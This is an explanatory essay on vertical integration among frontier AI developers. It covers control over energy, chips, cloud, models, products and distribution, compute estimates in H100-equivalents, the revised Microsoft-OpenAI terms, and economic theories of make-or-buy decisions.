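# Vertical integration in frontier AI firms: compute, models, products and claims of responsible development

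## What a frontier AI firm consists of

A frontier AI firm is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, covers five such developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies, while the other three are part of Google, Meta and SpaceX.

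The public knows frontier AI firms mostly through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each assistant depends on equipment, software and contracts, which can be divided into six layers: energy and data centres, chips, cloud service, models, products, and distribution to users. A different company could run each layer, but the firms that build the most capable models increasingly control several.

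### One request, from the app to the power supply

The Claude phone app, which collects a user's question and displays the answer, belongs to the product layer. Requests can also reach the model by other routes, which make up the distribution layer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering account of faults in August and September 2025, describes three: Anthropic's own API (an interface that other companies pay to use so that their software can send requests to a model), Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI.

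The question next goes to a pool of servers. Anthropic keeps separate pools for ordinary and very long inputs, and one of the 2025 faults sent short questions to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and users got poorer answers. The cloud service layer rents out servers, along with the networks and software that let many customers share them. Companies that run data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers.

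The model, which runs on the servers, is a very large set of numbers that turns a piece of text into a probability for each possible next word. Software picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Claude is too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads it over tens of chips or more. These are accelerators, chips built for AI calculations: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of how AI might develop, explains that AI firms use accelerators because most of the arithmetic can run in parallel, and accelerators do parallel work far more efficiently than ordinary processors.

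The layers affect one another. In August 2025 Anthropic changed the code that picks the next word, and the change triggered a hidden bug two layers below the product, in the compiler that translates programs into instructions for Google's TPUs. On some requests the bug excluded the most probable word, which led to bad prose in the product. Anthropic could undo its own change, but it had to work with the compiler's engineers to fix the compiler.

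The building and its electricity are at the bottom of the chain. Google measured this stage for its assistant, Gemini. A prompt travels from the edge of Google's network to a machine that combines a host (an ordinary processor with memory) and one or more trays of accelerators. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours. The accelerators used 58% of that, the host 25%, idle machines held in reserve for surges or breakdowns 10%, and cooling, power conversion and other overhead about 8%. The narrower method common in earlier studies would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google could measure all of this because it operates the whole system; a firm that rents its machines would need energy data from their owners.

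### Training, inference, experiments and the units of compute

Answering a question in this way is called inference, which means running a finished model. Training produces the model. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, divide training into pretraining, which uses vast amounts of data to produce a general-purpose "foundation model", and fine-tuning, which adapts that model to particular tasks with smaller, usually labelled, sets of examples. Researchers also run many experiments to find out which ideas are worth a full training run. Outsiders tend to overlook these experiments, but Epoch AI estimates that they and other research, rather than final training runs, used most of OpenAI's research and development computing capacity in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing capacity about evenly between inference and research and development.

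The industry calls this capacity compute, and all three activities use it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, that when GPUs run short, OpenAI almost always favours research over the product, although it may temporarily divert some to a feature that suddenly becomes popular. A firm can make that choice only with machines it controls. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity to research.

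Firms often state their compute as electrical power. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts (1.9 billion watts) at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Google's figure for a median prompt is 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a site drawing one gigawatt could answer about four billion prompts in an hour, which suggests that much of the demand comes from training, experiments and tasks heavier than a short chat. An announced figure may refer to the computing equipment alone ("IT power") or to the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7 for the ratio of facility power to IT power. It reads OpenAI's figure as IT power and puts the chance that this is wrong at 10%.

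Power is also a poor guide to computing capacity, since newer chips do more calculations per watt. Analysts therefore convert a mix of AI chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit (low-precision) operations a chip can in theory perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two thirds of an H100.

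How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips it powers. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts had powered only H100s, at about 1,450 watts each including a share of the surrounding equipment, it would have supported about 1.3 million chips. But much of the fleet consisted of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which typically do the work of two and a half H100s for less than one and a half times the power. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That interval is wide even though OpenAI has disclosed more about its compute than any other developer, and H100-equivalents measure only the chips' rated peak performance.

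### Five degrees of control

Vertical integration is one firm's control of two or more successive layers that separate firms could run. A firm integrates backward when it moves towards its suppliers, as when a model developer acquires data centres, and forward when it moves towards its customers, as when the developer launches an app. Most disputes about whether an AI company is "integrated" are about what counts as control. A firm can have some control over a layer in five ways, which differ a good deal in strength.

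A firm that owns an asset decides who uses it, may sell it or rent it out, and bears the loss if it stands idle. Google owns most of its compute, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around a quarter of the world's total. An AI laboratory does not necessarily get to use all the compute its parent company owns. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

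A long lease lets the firm use an asset for years while someone else owns it. The firm does not have to raise the purchase price, but it is obliged to keep paying rent. In August 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with funds managed by Macquarie and with GIC of Singapore. Together they own a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, which builds data centres to Anthropic's needs and leases them to it (Macquarie, 2026). In comparable deals, a separate company borrows money and owns the chips or the building, and the rent pays off the debt. Epoch AI describes how Broadcom and Google, which gain when more TPUs go into service, have agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop.

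A purchase commitment is a contractual promise to buy future capacity, often owed whether or not the buyer uses it. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI has one with the cloud company TensorWave for 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years, equal to about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The supplier still owns the machines. The security of the buyer's supply depends on the exit terms, which headlines tend to leave out. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029. According to SpaceX's prospectus, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The three-year contract therefore secured Anthropic about three months of supply, worth about $3.75 billion at the full rate.

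An AI firm can also hold equity in a supplier, which gives it a share in the supplier's fortunes and perhaps a voice in its decisions, but does not itself supply chips. AMD has given OpenAI a warrant, the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares on preset terms. According to OpenAI, the first portion vests when it deploys its first gigawatt of AMD hardware and the rest as its purchases grow to six gigawatts, with further conditions on AMD's share price. Suppliers also invest in their customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold stakes in Anthropic, but such stakes do not necessarily bring control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the prospectus for its public share sale, describes a class of shares that generally carries no votes and is held mainly by "strategic business partners".

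The weakest hold a firm can have on an input is to buy it at the market price, with no commitment on either side. Start-ups that rent GPUs by the hour do this, as do software companies that pay for Claude by usage. These buyers can leave at any time, but they are exposed to price changes. Epoch AI noted that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Why "integrated" is a matter of degree

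One firm can stand at several of these degrees at once, as Anthropic does. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reviews the version of the company's prospectus published in October 2026. Anthropic raised the $567 billion figure a few weeks later. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it uses its own software to decide which work runs on which supplier's chips. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it has also begun to lease capacity in data centres that partners will secure, power and manage for it. It sells Claude directly and through all three clouds.

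| Layer | Anthropic's position in late 2026 | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and data centres | Partners own and run the sites | Long lease |
| Chips | Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD design them; Anthropic rents or leases them | Purchase commitment, long lease |
| Cloud service | Three hyperscalers and others supply it; Anthropic's software allocates the work | Purchase commitment |
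| Models | Anthropic trains Claude | Ownership |
| Products | Anthropic runs the Claude app, the API and Claude Code | Ownership |
| Distribution | Direct sales, plus three clouds that are also rivals | Ownership of the direct channel only |

Anthropic is integrated from the model upwards but owns very little below it. Global Data Center Hub (2026), a newsletter for data-centre investors, reports two figures from the prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Judged by the assets it owns, Anthropic is a tenant, but the leases bind it to particular buildings and chips for years, with much of an owner's exposure and only part of an owner's freedom. Anthropic also warned investors that its cloud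 suppliers compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs".

This is common for laboratories that did not develop inside a technology company. According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Two starting points and two questions

Google and OpenAI began integrating from different positions. Google already had data centres, chips of its own design, the users of its search engine and a research group, Google Brain, which developed the transformer, the architecture beneath today's language models. In 2014 it bought the laboratory DeepMind, which, as Vipra and Korinek recount, it merged with Google Brain in 2023. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory with none of these assets. In July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment and an exclusive computing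 partnership, under which OpenAI would move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Fortune (2019) observed that some of the cash might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. OpenAI has since added other suppliers. Altman told a16z, "I was always against vertical integration," and he now thinks he was wrong.

He reasons that infrastructure makes the research possible and research makes the products possible, so the three are really one thing. The first question in judging such a firm is whether it makes sense for one company to do so much at once, given the cost of its machines, its contractual commitments and what its customers pay. The claim that it must do all three is convenient for a company that wants to grow, so it needs checking against those figures.

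The other question is whether the firm's claims of responsibility match its conduct. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gives its public benefit purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Delaware law requires the firm to balance that purpose against the financial interests of its stockholders and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Because the law requires only that the firm weigh these interests, its record is the only evidence of how it has done so. The size of the leases also matters, because the firm owes rent whether or not a model is ready to release.

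## Establishing what each firm controls

To judge whether a firm should do so much at once, we need to know which parts it controls. One way to find out is to make a table with a row for each firm and a column for each layer. Each cell gives the strongest form of control that a document supports: ownership, long lease, purchase commitment, equity stake or purchase at the market price. Every entry needs a date, because contracts in this industry change within months, and a cell stays blank if there is no good evidence for it.

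The chip column should record both who designs the chips and who owns them, because a firm can own a hundred thousand Nvidia chips and have no say in their design.

### Which documents settle which cells

Securities filings are the best place to start, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in them. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, lists 58 million square feet of premises that it owns and 54 million that it leases. It also lists $34.6 billion of commitments for construction, mostly of data centres. These figures justify entering "owns and leases" in the first column, although the floor space includes offices. The chip column is harder to fill in, because Microsoft mentions "custom-built silicon" without giving a quantity. Microsoft also tells investors that its AI offerings "span every layer of the technology stack", which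 is true but doesn't show how much control Microsoft has over each layer.

A supplier's filing can include information that its customer does not publish. The passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison reproduced gives the terms of Anthropic's contract and says that SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic. Some filings identify customers only indirectly. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

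Company posts are useful for contract terms that both sides have announced, and sometimes for capacity. They are weaker evidence about rivals. For example, the main figure for Anthropic's data-centre power at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors.

Satellite images and power data help establish what is running at a site. Epoch AI's satellite-based model indicated that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January 2026. Such evidence reveals little about who is using the machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, but relies on press reports to identify Anthropic as the main user.

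### The table

| Firm | Energy and data centres | Chips | Cloud service | Models | Products | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns (Dec 2025); rents some from SpaceX (Oct 2026) | Designs and owns TPUs; owns Nvidia chips (Dec 2025) | Owns Google Cloud (Feb 2026) | Owns Gemini (2026) | Owns Gemini app (2026) | Owns Search and its cloud channel (2026) |
| OpenAI | Purchase commitments (2026) | Mostly Nvidia, through clouds (Dec 2025); own chip on the way (Sept 2026) | Purchase commitments, including $250 billion to Azure (Oct 2025) | Owns GPT; Microsoft has a licence (Apr 2026) | Owns ChatGPT (2026) | Owns direct channel; may sell on any cloud (Apr 2026) |
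| Anthropic | Long leases and purchase commitments (late 2026) | Rents or leases others' designs (late 2026) | Purchase commitments (late 2026) | Owns Claude (late 2026) | Owns Claude app and Claude Code (late 2026) | Owns direct channel; also sells on three rival clouds (late 2026) |
| SpaceX with xAI | Owns Colossus 1 and 2 (May 2026) | Owns Nvidia chips (Dec 2025) | Rents out its own capacity (May 2026) | Owns Grok (May 2026) | Owns Grok app and Cursor (2026) | Owns the social network X (2026) |
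| Meta | Owns; also rents from several clouds (2026) | Owns Nvidia and AMD chips; few of its own design (Dec 2025) | No major cloud business (Dec 2025) | Owns (2026) | Owns Meta AI (2026) | Owns Facebook and Instagram (2026) |
| Microsoft | Owns and leases (June 2026) | Owns mostly Nvidia chips (Dec 2025); some of its own design (June 2026) | Owns Azure (June 2026) | Licence from OpenAI (Apr 2026) and a stake in it (June 2026); own models less mature (May 2026) | Owns Copilot (June 2026) | Owns Windows and Microsoft 365 (June 2026) |
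| Amazon | Owns (Dec 2025) | Designs and owns Trainium; owns Nvidia chips (Dec 2025) | Owns AWS (2026) | Stake in Anthropic (2026); own models less mature (May 2026) | Owns Alexa (2026) | Owns Bedrock, which also sells rivals' models (May 2026) |
| Alibaba | Owns (2026) | Designs some, buys others (2026) | Owns Alibaba Cloud (2026) | Owns Qwen (2026) | Owns Qwen app (2026) | Owns shopping apps and its cloud channel (2026) |
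| DeepSeek | | Uses some Huawei chips (2026) | No cloud business (2026) | Owns; publishes the weights (2026) | Owns app and API (2026) | Owns direct channel; others can host its models (2026) |

Google has the strongest position among the American firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes almost 4 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owns to TPUs, which Google designs itself. The other American hyperscalers had acquired most of their compute from Nvidia. Google still depends on outside manufacturers, however. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that current accelerators need, one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms supply essentially all the high-bandwidth memory. A company that designs its own accelerator avoids Nvidia's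 prices but still competes for capacity at much the same factories.

Microsoft and Amazon are strong everywhere except in frontier models. Both train their own large models, but Epoch AI considered these less mature than Google's or Meta's in May 2026. Both also hold stakes in laboratories that compete with them. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft recorded gains on its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. SpaceX reached its position by buying xAI. Until then, xAI had been the only major developer focused purely on AI that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

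The entries for Alibaba and DeepSeek are less certain because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) initially covers only the largest American developers, and the group's count of Huawei's chips relies on third-party estimates. Alibaba broadly resembles Google, with a cloud business, chip designs and a family of models under one owner. DeepSeek mainly controls its models. Huawei supplies some of its chips, much as Nvidia supplies OpenAI's clouds. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, so any company with suitable machines can serve them to its own customers. This gives up much of DeepSeek's control over distribution in return for wider use. China's six leading AI firms are also smaller businesses, earning about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

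### How much compute each laboratory uses

The table does not show scale. Epoch AI published estimates for the end of 2025 in May 2026, and warned that they were more tentative than its usual data. The method depended on what each firm had disclosed:

- **OpenAI:** Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.
- **Anthropic:** It started from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo and from about 500,000 H100-equivalents at Project Rainier. Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so Epoch AI put the total at 1 million or more.
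- **xAI:** The two Colossus sites came to about 550,000. Smaller sites and rented machines brought the total to between 600,000 and 700,000.
- **Google and Meta:** Estimates of chip purchases gave about 5 million owned by Google, around half of it for Google Cloud, and 2.3 million owned by Meta.

In September 2026 Epoch AI replaced these with estimates from statistical models. Each model runs many times, with a new random value for every uncertain input each time. The estimate is the median result, given with the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

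| Laboratory | May 2026 estimate, H100-equivalents | September 2026 median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Somewhat under half of Google's running total | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | At least 1 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's running total | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
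| SpaceXAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Both sets of figures describe December 2025, and the fleets have grown a lot since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that its 2026 compute budget was $50 billion, about three times the previous year's spending. Epoch AI expects this spending to more than triple OpenAI's capacity, since newer chips also do more per dollar.

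### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

A reader can roughly reproduce the OpenAI estimate by hand from the power each kind of chip draws, the computation it performs and the mix of chips in the fleet.

A typical H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU. Networking and other computing equipment add about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. A GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, draws 1,833 watts in its server, or 2,090 with that other equipment, and counts as 2.53 H100s. OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales shortly before, which gives about 1.48 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) for every Blackwell.

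For each Blackwell chip, then, the fleet has:

- computing capacity of 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents
- power of (1.48 × 1,453) + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts

Dividing the first by the second gives about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts corresponds to about 1.80 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model gives a slightly lower median of 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older A100 chips, which do less computation per watt.

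Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate of OpenAI's compute against the company's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year at the GPU-hour prices of the time. The two estimates agree, which is reassuring because they depend on mostly different data. They agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending.

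The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. The model assumes that Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than the rest of the fleet, accounted for about half of the power, which lowers the average to 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The power figure from OpenAI's memo is a bigger concern. Spending reports suggest that the memo overstated Anthropic's capacity, even though OpenAI had a reason to understate it and make its own lead look larger. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but by the memo's figures it had about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year, but cannot yet say which is right.

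### Counting a parent's chips as its laboratory's

Google DeepMind uses about a third of the compute that Google owns, though commentators often credit an AI laboratory with everything its parent company owns. Epoch AI's model starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents Google owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running. Half of those served Google Cloud, where DeepMind's share was perhaps 35%, mostly to answer requests from business customers. The other half served Google's internal needs, where DeepMind's share was perhaps 57%. That puts DeepMind's overall share at 46% of the running fleet, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

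The two DeepMind shares are largely informed guesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported almost $17 billion for 2025 in a cost line that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, which suggests that DeepMind was working on a similar scale. But Google also needs AI chips for advertising, search, maps and translation.

Meta's case is similar. Of the 2.3 million H100-equivalents it owned, about 1.7 million were running. Many of those ran the systems that select posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which is a very profitable use. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half, with a range from a third to 80%, and describes the estimate as "pretty rough". So although Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, its lab probably had much less to work with.

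Firms also rent compute from their rivals, which makes it even harder to count what each one controls. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but SpaceX's own laboratory could use only about 1.1 million because Anthropic was renting most of the rest. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

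It is also unclear who controls the machines that cloud companies use to run a laboratory's models for their own customers. Epoch AI counts these machines as Anthropic's when they run its models, because Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. It leaves the compute Microsoft used in this way out of OpenAI's total, because OpenAI did not pay for it and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue. Including or excluding this compute can change either laboratory's total by 10% to 25%, so a comparison of the two partly reflects their accounting.

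### Counting announced capacity as running capacity

An announcement usually describes the computing capacity a company hopes to have in several years. Before that capacity can train a model, someone must build the site, connect the power, and buy, deliver and install the chips. Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Technical faults can also delay installation, as overheating racks did for many GB200 systems in early 2025.

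A supplier's accounts can show how far a deal has progressed. In 2025 Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's filing for the first quarter of 2026 reported revenue of about $2 billion. Two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of it, and no other customer exceeded 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was paying at most $200 million a quarter several months after the deal was announced, about a third of the contract's average rate.

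Forecasts need the same caution. OpenAI internally forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Entering 12 gigawatts in the table today would credit the company with more than six times its last disclosed capacity. A signed contract belongs in the table as a purchase commitment, with its signing date. It counts as running capacity once power data, a supplier's revenue or satellite images show that the machines are on.

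### Microsoft and OpenAI: between owner and supplier

Microsoft's entry in the models column does not fit any of the five degrees of control. Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models, a minority stake in OpenAI and a large contract to supply it with compute. Together these give it more than access bought at the market price, but less than ownership of the models.

OpenAI and Microsoft used to have a closer relationship. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) recounts that Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025, but the companies kept many other restrictions. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft told investors at the time that it would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and that Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's API, until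 2030 or the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

The companies replaced those terms on April 27, 2026. As Microsoft (2026) sets them out, they are:

- **Licence:** Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively.
- **Cloud:** OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and new products reach Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.
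- **OpenAI's payments to Microsoft:** OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.
- **Microsoft's payments to OpenAI:** Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the last change as what Microsoft received in return for giving up exclusivity. Microsoft now keeps everything it earns from reselling OpenAI's models on Azure, but Amazon can sell the same models. OpenAI now has a stronger reason to win customers directly, because it gets no share of Microsoft's sales.

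The $250 billion purchase commitment remained in place after the change. *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, from the Polish technology site CentrumXP, reports the commitment and Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI, valued at $135 billion, from Microsoft's accounts for the year to June 2026. By then, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised to invest.

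A useful test of control is what each side would keep if they fell out. Microsoft could go on using OpenAI's models under its licence, which puts it in a much stronger position than a customer who pays by usage. Unlike a parent company, however, it could not keep the models from its rivals, and nothing in the announced terms gives it a parent's power to decide what OpenAI trains or when a model is ready. OpenAI would be free to sell elsewhere but would still have to honour a very large Azure contract.

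Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI as a customer. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion, about 7% of its total revenue, from cloud services and revenue share under its commercial agreements with OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts the figure for the following quarter at $10 billion, or about 11%, more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

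## Deciding what to own and what to buy

OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone for its data centres, which suited Sam Altman's old belief that a company should do one thing. In the a16z interview, released on 8 October 2025, he explained why he had dropped that belief. He said specialised companies should be able to supply one another in an efficient economy, but "in our case, at least, it hasn't really" worked that way, and OpenAI had needed to do more things than it expected. He made a partial exception for Nvidia, whose chips many companies can use. His example in favour of vertical integration was the iPhone, which he thinks is the most incredible product the technology industry has made.

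In his a16z interview, Altman named no supplier that had let OpenAI down, so the interview is better evidence of what he believes than of what went wrong. He also said that a bet of this size needed support from much of the industry, from electricity to the distribution of models, and he promised more partnerships. OpenAI's main step after he changed his mind was to sign very large purchase contracts, which give it less control than ownership would.

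In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), offers the rule "Build for breadth, own for leverage." OpenAI buys from many suppliers (she lists ten) so that it can send each job to the best system for the money and keep prices in check. It builds for itself where designing several parts together brings a real advantage. The rule is sensible, but a firm can use it to justify almost any decision after the fact, since a purchase from a supplier counts as breadth and an acquisition as leverage. To use it to choose, a firm has to decide beforehand what benefit it expects from control. Economists have studied what those benefits might be for almost ninety years.

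### What it costs to use a market

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. One long contract saves some of that work, but the further ahead it runs, the less the buyer can say about what it will want. So the buyer pays for the right to decide the details later, within limits, much as an employer does with an employee. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main points in advance.

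Some kinds of compute are easier to describe in a contract than others. An hour on a standard GPU is simple to specify, but it is hard to do the same for a data centre meant for a model that nobody has designed yet.

Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), gives a way to predict which purchases will cause trouble. If an asset is generic, or worth about as much to other users, a simple contract works well because either side can go elsewhere. If it is specific to one relationship, the buyer may have many bidders before signing but only one afterwards. The two sides then have to negotiate over every surprise, whereas a common owner can settle it by giving an order.

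By this test, Nvidia's GPUs are fairly generic, so SpaceX can use those at its Colossus sites or rent them to Anthropic. A building with a grid connection is more specific because nobody can move it. Software tuned to one maker's chips is also more specific, and a chip designed around one laboratory's models may be the most specific asset.

Research on other industries supports the general prediction. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) surveys studies of manufacturers that could make or buy parts and equipment. Manufacturers were more likely to make an input when it required specific investments, when it was complex and when conditions were uncertain. Williamson counts more than 800 tests of the theory by 2006, most of them favourable. But these studies mostly explain when firms integrate, and few measure whether the firms did better as a result.

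In AI, the relevant evidence would be repeated renegotiation, disputes and delays over specific inputs, followed by fewer of them once a firm brings the work in-house. OpenAI and Microsoft changed the main terms of their contract three times between January 2025 and April 2026, which suggests that the contract was hard to maintain. But the two companies also adapted to large changes without merging.

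Coase's theory also implies a limit to integration, since a firm should grow only until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying in the market. He expected managers to make more mistakes as they oversaw more activities and those activities became less alike. A frontier AI firm that negotiates for electricity, designs chips and runs a consumer app is an extreme case. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said that infrastructure was taking most of his time and that OpenAI turned down dozens of product ideas.

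Sora, OpenAI's video generator, shows how hard it is to choose which products to build. In October 2025 Altman defended it to a16z as useful for research and as a way to prepare society for convincing fake video, and said it would use only a small part of OpenAI's compute. By the time of Kantrowitz's 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, OpenAI had shut down video generation and was preparing a "superapp" for business and coding. The shutdown could be a sign that Sora was a distraction or that OpenAI is disciplined about dropping products. Either way, closing an app costs a firm much less than abandoning a half-built data centre.

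### Hold-up, and what ownership changes

Once one side has made a specific investment, the other can demand a better deal, a problem economists call hold-up. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract covers everything. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book sells unexpectedly well and the contract doesn't cover a second printing, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. They define ownership as the right to make every decision that the contract has not assigned to someone else.

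That right affects what people invest beforehand. Suppose a laboratory could spend $6 million fitting its software to one supplier's chips, which would save $10 million, but only on those chips. At the next renewal the supplier can threaten to walk away, so the two split the saving equally. The laboratory would spend $6 million to get back $5 million, so it doesn't do the work. If it owned the chip business, it would keep the whole saving and gain $4 million.

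Suppose the supplier's owner could also add $10 million to the chip's value through effort that costs him $4 million. While he owns the business, he can bargain for half of that gain, so the effort pays. If the laboratory buys him out, it controls the chip and can use any improvement without paying him extra, so he has no reason to make the effort. In this made-up case, the purchase gains $4 million on the laboratory's side and loses $6 million on the supplier's, so the two should stay separate, though with different numbers it would pay to merge. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another when gaining control helps the buyer's managers more than losing it hurts the seller's.

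Williamson explains why a buyer can't easily escape this trade-off by promising to leave the acquired business alone except where interference helps: the promise is hard to keep. The new owner controls the accounts and can move profit from one division to another, while the managers of the acquired business may take less care of equipment they no longer own. Neither side can easily prove what the other has done.

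When output is easy to measure, a firm can benefit from an outside contractor's stronger incentives. Lafontaine and Slade describe Pierre Azoulay's study of drug companies, which tended to contract out clinical trials that mainly produced data and run in-house those that also depended on knowledge. An AI firm that divided its work similarly would rent standard GPU-hours and keep its research in-house. A firm that owns a supplier can restore some of the stronger incentives by letting the supplier sell to outsiders. Google and Amazon, for example, both rent chips of their own design to Anthropic, which has other suppliers to choose from.

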